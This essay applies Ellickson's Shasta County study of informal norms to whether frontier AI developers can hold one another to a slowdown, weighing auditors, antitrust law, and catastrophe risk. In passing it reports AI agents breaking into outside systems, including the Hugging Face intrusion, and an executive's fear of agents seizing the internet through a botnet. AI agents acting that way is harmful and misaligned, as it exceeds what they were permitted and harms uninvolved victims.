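One could conclude from this record that dangerous AI needs a single power to decide what everyone may build, because rivals cannot restrain themselves without one. On this argument, a developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to companies that don't, and dangerous systems arrive almost as soon as before. Each developer sees this and keeps going, even if all of them would rather slow down together. They can promise to do so, but nobody above them can hold them to it.

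In 2023 an open letter called on all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

By November 2026, developers were asking for binding laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, he wrote that a legal mandate was "the only way to ensure universal compliance". Such a law would bind several competing companies, which is much less than giving a single power control of all dangerous AI. The Shasta case is not evidence against such laws, since the ranchers lived under a county board, courts and a sheriff.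 It bears only on the stronger claim that nothing short of a single controller would be enough.

### The rebuttal and its premises

The rebuttal from Shasta County has three premises:

1. Neighbors there kept order in disputes over cattle without anyone compelling them.
2. They managed this because of certain conditions, such as small losses and long acquaintance.
3. AI developers meet those conditions.

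If all three are true, developers should be able to restrain one another too.

Property law backed the ranchers' custom of feeding each other's strays, though no official made them do it. In *Norms and Law*, the legal scholar Richman distinguishes custom that works because credible legal rights back it ("the shadow of the law") from "order without law", a phrase he borrows from the title of Ellickson's book on Shasta County. But much of what happened there seems closer to the shadow of the law.

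Nobody knows which of the conditions are necessary, because Ellickson had no second county that lacked one of them and was otherwise the same. Whalers seem to have used norms to settle claims to very valuable whales, which suggests that losses don't always have to be small.

Shasta County alone refutes the claim that rivals never restrain themselves without a single controller, and it isn't the only example. Zdybel, who studies law and economics, lists research on informal norms among migrants, within industries, between countries and in places without a state. But the list doesn't show how often such norms succeed, because groups whose norms failed may have broken up and left little to study. A defender of the single controller could still argue that self-restraint fails too often for something as dangerous as AI. Shasta County is evidence against that claim only to the extent that AI developers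 resemble the ranchers.

Several writers have defended private rules for AI on other grounds. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call voluntary standards, which companies and other interested parties develop together, the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, discuss how private people and organizations create order and protect property, a subject close to Ellickson's. R Street's *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) relies on courts and existing law as a backstop when developers break their promises. *Lex Reformatica* (2026) discusses work by Chagal-Feferkorn and Elkin-Koren on a different question, in which they compare AI's own decisions to private rules. None of these writers seems to check whether Ellickson's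 conditions hold for frontier developers.

### Small losses and even risks

Grazing by stray cattle did little enough damage that a rancher could forgive it or wait for a favor in return. The best-known intrusion of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in, also did little damage. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry, but it can be compared with what developers could repay. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations of $1 trillion or more. If the damage came to $300 billion, a company worth $1 trillion would owe almost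 a third of its value, and if people died, it could not repay the loss at all. Developers meet this condition for the accidents they have had, but not for the ones that make people want a single controller.

Ranchers also put up with strays because their own cattle might stray next. Several developers' agents have broken into other organizations' systems, so each developer has reason to be patient with the rest. But the known victims have mostly been outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the Australian government. Patience between developers doesn't help these victims, and may even help developers excuse one another.

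A slowdown also affects developers unequally, because a leading company can use it to keep its lead while the others lose a chance to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Two ranchers with different numbers of cattle could split the cost of a fence in proportion to their herds, but developers have no accepted way to divide the burden of a slowdown.

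### Dealings without a known end

Developers deal with each other on many matters. They compete for the same researchers and meet in the same industry forum, and some have invested in their rivals. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that Microsoft, which builds its own models, owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and shares its revenue through 2030. Like a rancher who cheats a neighbor, a developer that cheats a rival may later need that rival's help.

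This restrains a company only if it cares enough about next year. In the fence example, Reed kept mending if next year counted at least half as much to him as this year. If skipping once had brought him $2,000 instead of $40, he would have kept mending only if next year counted at least 99 percent as much. A developer might expect a similarly large gain if it thought the first company whose AI could build its own successor would stay ahead forever. It would also have little reason to fear what rivals might do afterward.

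So far, no company has taken a lasting lead. When Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, Amodei described the lead it was giving up as "several-month", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But companies will act on what they believe about the future, and Amodei has written that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If developers come to see each other as rivals who must not be allowed to build AI first, their long acquaintance will have the least effect on their behavior when restraint is most important.

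### What rivals can see

Rivals can see a new model's release as easily as ranchers saw a stray, but a training run can go on for months without outsiders knowing. A norm against early release would therefore be easier to enforce than a norm against early training. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. However, the intrusions of 2026 show that a model can do harm before anyone releases it.

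On November 30, Anthropic said it had delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January. The Tech Trenches essay objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. It still concludes that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there carries legal risk, so securities law gives outsiders their best reason to trust this voluntary restraint.

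Embedded evaluators, the closest thing developers have to observant neighbors, could make up for some of this. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they are getting less access than the companies promised. The government has also begun to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. If evaluators and auditors could confirm each company's training schedule to the others, this condition would be much closer to being met.

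### Retaliation that does not add to the danger

The ranchers could start with gossip and gradually become harsher. Amodei describes something similar in recruiting. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

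This is the best evidence that developers can discipline each other with little effort, because each candidate only has to make a remark and no one has to organize it. But it is one executive's account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. A company that expects a permanent lead may also care little about losing a few recruits.

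Punishing a rival for going too fast is harder. The obvious response is to go faster too, which adds to the danger and looks like ordinary competition. A developer that drops a safety test to get even puts millions of strangers at risk, whereas a rancher who stopped mending a fence left only himself and his neighbor somewhat worse off. Cutting off a rival's access to chips or computing power would target the rival more directly, but it would also hurt the rival's customers and risk a lawsuit.

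Promises that nobody enforces may also lose their effect. The philosopher Floridi argues that in international AI governance, repeated urgent declarations gradually lose credibility without enforcement.

### Property and police

Developers own their computers and models, can sue over contracts, and can call the police about a break-in. Their ground rules for intrusions are therefore much the same as the ranchers' were. But they have no similarly clear boundary for the pace of development. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

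The ground rules are weaker still between countries, because no shared authority can settle a dispute between an American and a Chinese developer. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware) quotes China Daily describing the proposed slowdown as a "club" whose members wrote the rules before announcing the guest list. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which resembles the phone calls ranchers made about stray cattle, but the two countries have had little time to build the trust that made such calls routine.

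The rebuttal is also weaker if norms work only where a state already protects property and punishes violence, because Shasta County is then evidence that norms can work under a government, not that they can replace one. Amodei seems to accept this limit for his own industry. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

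### Routine matters and decisions to stop

Ellickson limited his hypothesis to workaday affairs, and some of what AI developers do for each other is close to workaday, such as the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's released models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that by April 2026 both companies and Google were also sharing information about outsiders who copy a model by collecting its answers. These are good conditions for a norm, because each company can be a victim of copying, sharing takes little effort, and the others will soon notice a partner that contributes nothing.

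Cooperation seems to have grown after the Hugging Face incident. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that the three companies had been working together for several weeks by mid-September. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that they had also discussed creating a new safety body.

| What a developer might do | Main cost to it | Who can tell whether it did | Likely antitrust risk in the United States |
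|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a victim about an intrusion | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits | The victim, if it finds out another way | Low |
| Share software flaws and signs of an attack | Staff time | The companies that receive them | Low, if it leaves out prices and plans |
| Test a rival's models | Staff time and some exposure of secrets | Both companies | Low for released models, less certain for unreleased ones |
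| Agree with rivals to delay a release | Sales | Everyone | High |
| Agree with rivals to stop a training run | Sales and its place in the race | Almost nobody without inspectors | High |

A developer that is honest about small matters might still refuse to make large sacrifices. Telling the victim about an intrusion is the closest equivalent to what a good rancher did, but even then a company has reason to stay quiet if the victim hasn't noticed. Making a habit of telling victims would still be worthwhile, because companies that exchange reports of small failures are more likely to hear about a dangerous one in time.

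Anthropic's own figures suggest roughly how much longer it would wait if its rivals had to wait too. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the company's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. He presented the 14 days as a first experiment and said the delay might grow, so the gap may not be permanent. But it is what one would expect from a company that thinks waiting is valuable and would fall too far behind if it waited much longer than its competitors.

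### Whose welfare the norms would serve

If Ellickson's hypothesis were true and developers met every condition except that the harm fell mainly on outsiders, they would tend to develop norms that maximize their own welfare. Felstead describes the risks of frontier AI as falling largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect developers to count those people's losses, except where lawsuits, lost customers or their own safety force them to.

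An agreement among carmakers shows what such a norm can look like. According to Clubic, the companies worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. This spared them from competing on cleaner cars and left everyone else with the pollution. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak safety test and call it the industry standard, and no one in the group would have reason to complain.

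AI developers share some of the danger, which improves matters a little, since a catastrophe would kill them and their families along with everyone else. But a company that counts only its own share of the loss will still take far more risk than the public would accept.

Smaller competitors are outsiders too. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A safety rule that costs $50 million a year to follow would be a minor expense for Google but could close a small company. Closing the company might be justified to prevent a disaster, but the large companies are poor judges of whether it is because they would gain from the closure.

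### Antitrust law and agreements to pause

Antitrust law exists partly to protect outsiders from agreements of this kind. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn a plain agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A joint decision to stop developing products could count as a plain agreement to limit output.

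Felstead tests this against a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and the other developers hear about the failure. They pause similar models until someone has found and reduced the danger. He compares three versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because the companies have agreed to nothing.
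- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. A court might accept this, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.
- The companies sign an agreement with each other to pause. This carries the most risk.

Firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating would make developers keep to a pause, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement. Antitrust law therefore leaves developers freest to use the loose social pressure that worked for ranchers. It hinders the formal checks that developers need because they can't watch each other as ranchers could.

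A good motive may not be a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* accordingly warns that a promise to slow down together would look much worse in court than joint safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

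Others think the obstacle is smaller. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that existing doctrine protects them. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, which is a reasonable worry given the carmakers' case.

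Routine cooperation carries less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The article cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Talk of a slowdown has already led to a lawsuit. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a proposed class action. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies coordinated to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying customers. The plaintiffs may struggle to show harm from a slowdown that hasn't happened, but defending such a case costs money, and losing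 one can mean paying triple damages.

Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department reopened this program in July and withdrew a 1987 letter four weeks later. A favorable letter would help a developer, but the developer could not count on it indefinitely. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute specifying when developers must stop, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The decision would then no longer depend on informal norms, and no single party would have to control AI.

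### When one failure is enough

The case for a single controller is most persuasive when one violation could be disastrous. Suppose six developers agree on a safety limit, and each has a 2 percent chance in any year of breaking it with catastrophic results. If those chances are independent, the chance that all six get through ten years without a catastrophe is only about 30 percent. In Shasta County, a rancher who broke a norm that rarely would be an excellent neighbor. Norms there could tolerate failures and even depend on them, because people learned whom to trust from how they handled a stray, but a catastrophe would leave no such chance to learn.

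With the same 2 percent annual risk, a single controller would have an 82 percent chance of getting through the ten years without a disaster. But its risk may be different, and at a little over 11 percent a year it would do no better than the six developers. Removing competition would take away one reason to hurry, but also the rivals who might expose a mistake or hire a worried employee. Nobody could get even with the controller if it abused its power.

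The choice therefore depends on how much more careful a single power would be and who could correct it. We can't learn either from the ranchers in Shasta County. The Hugging Face break-in is one reason to value separate companies, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that the agents responsible were its own.
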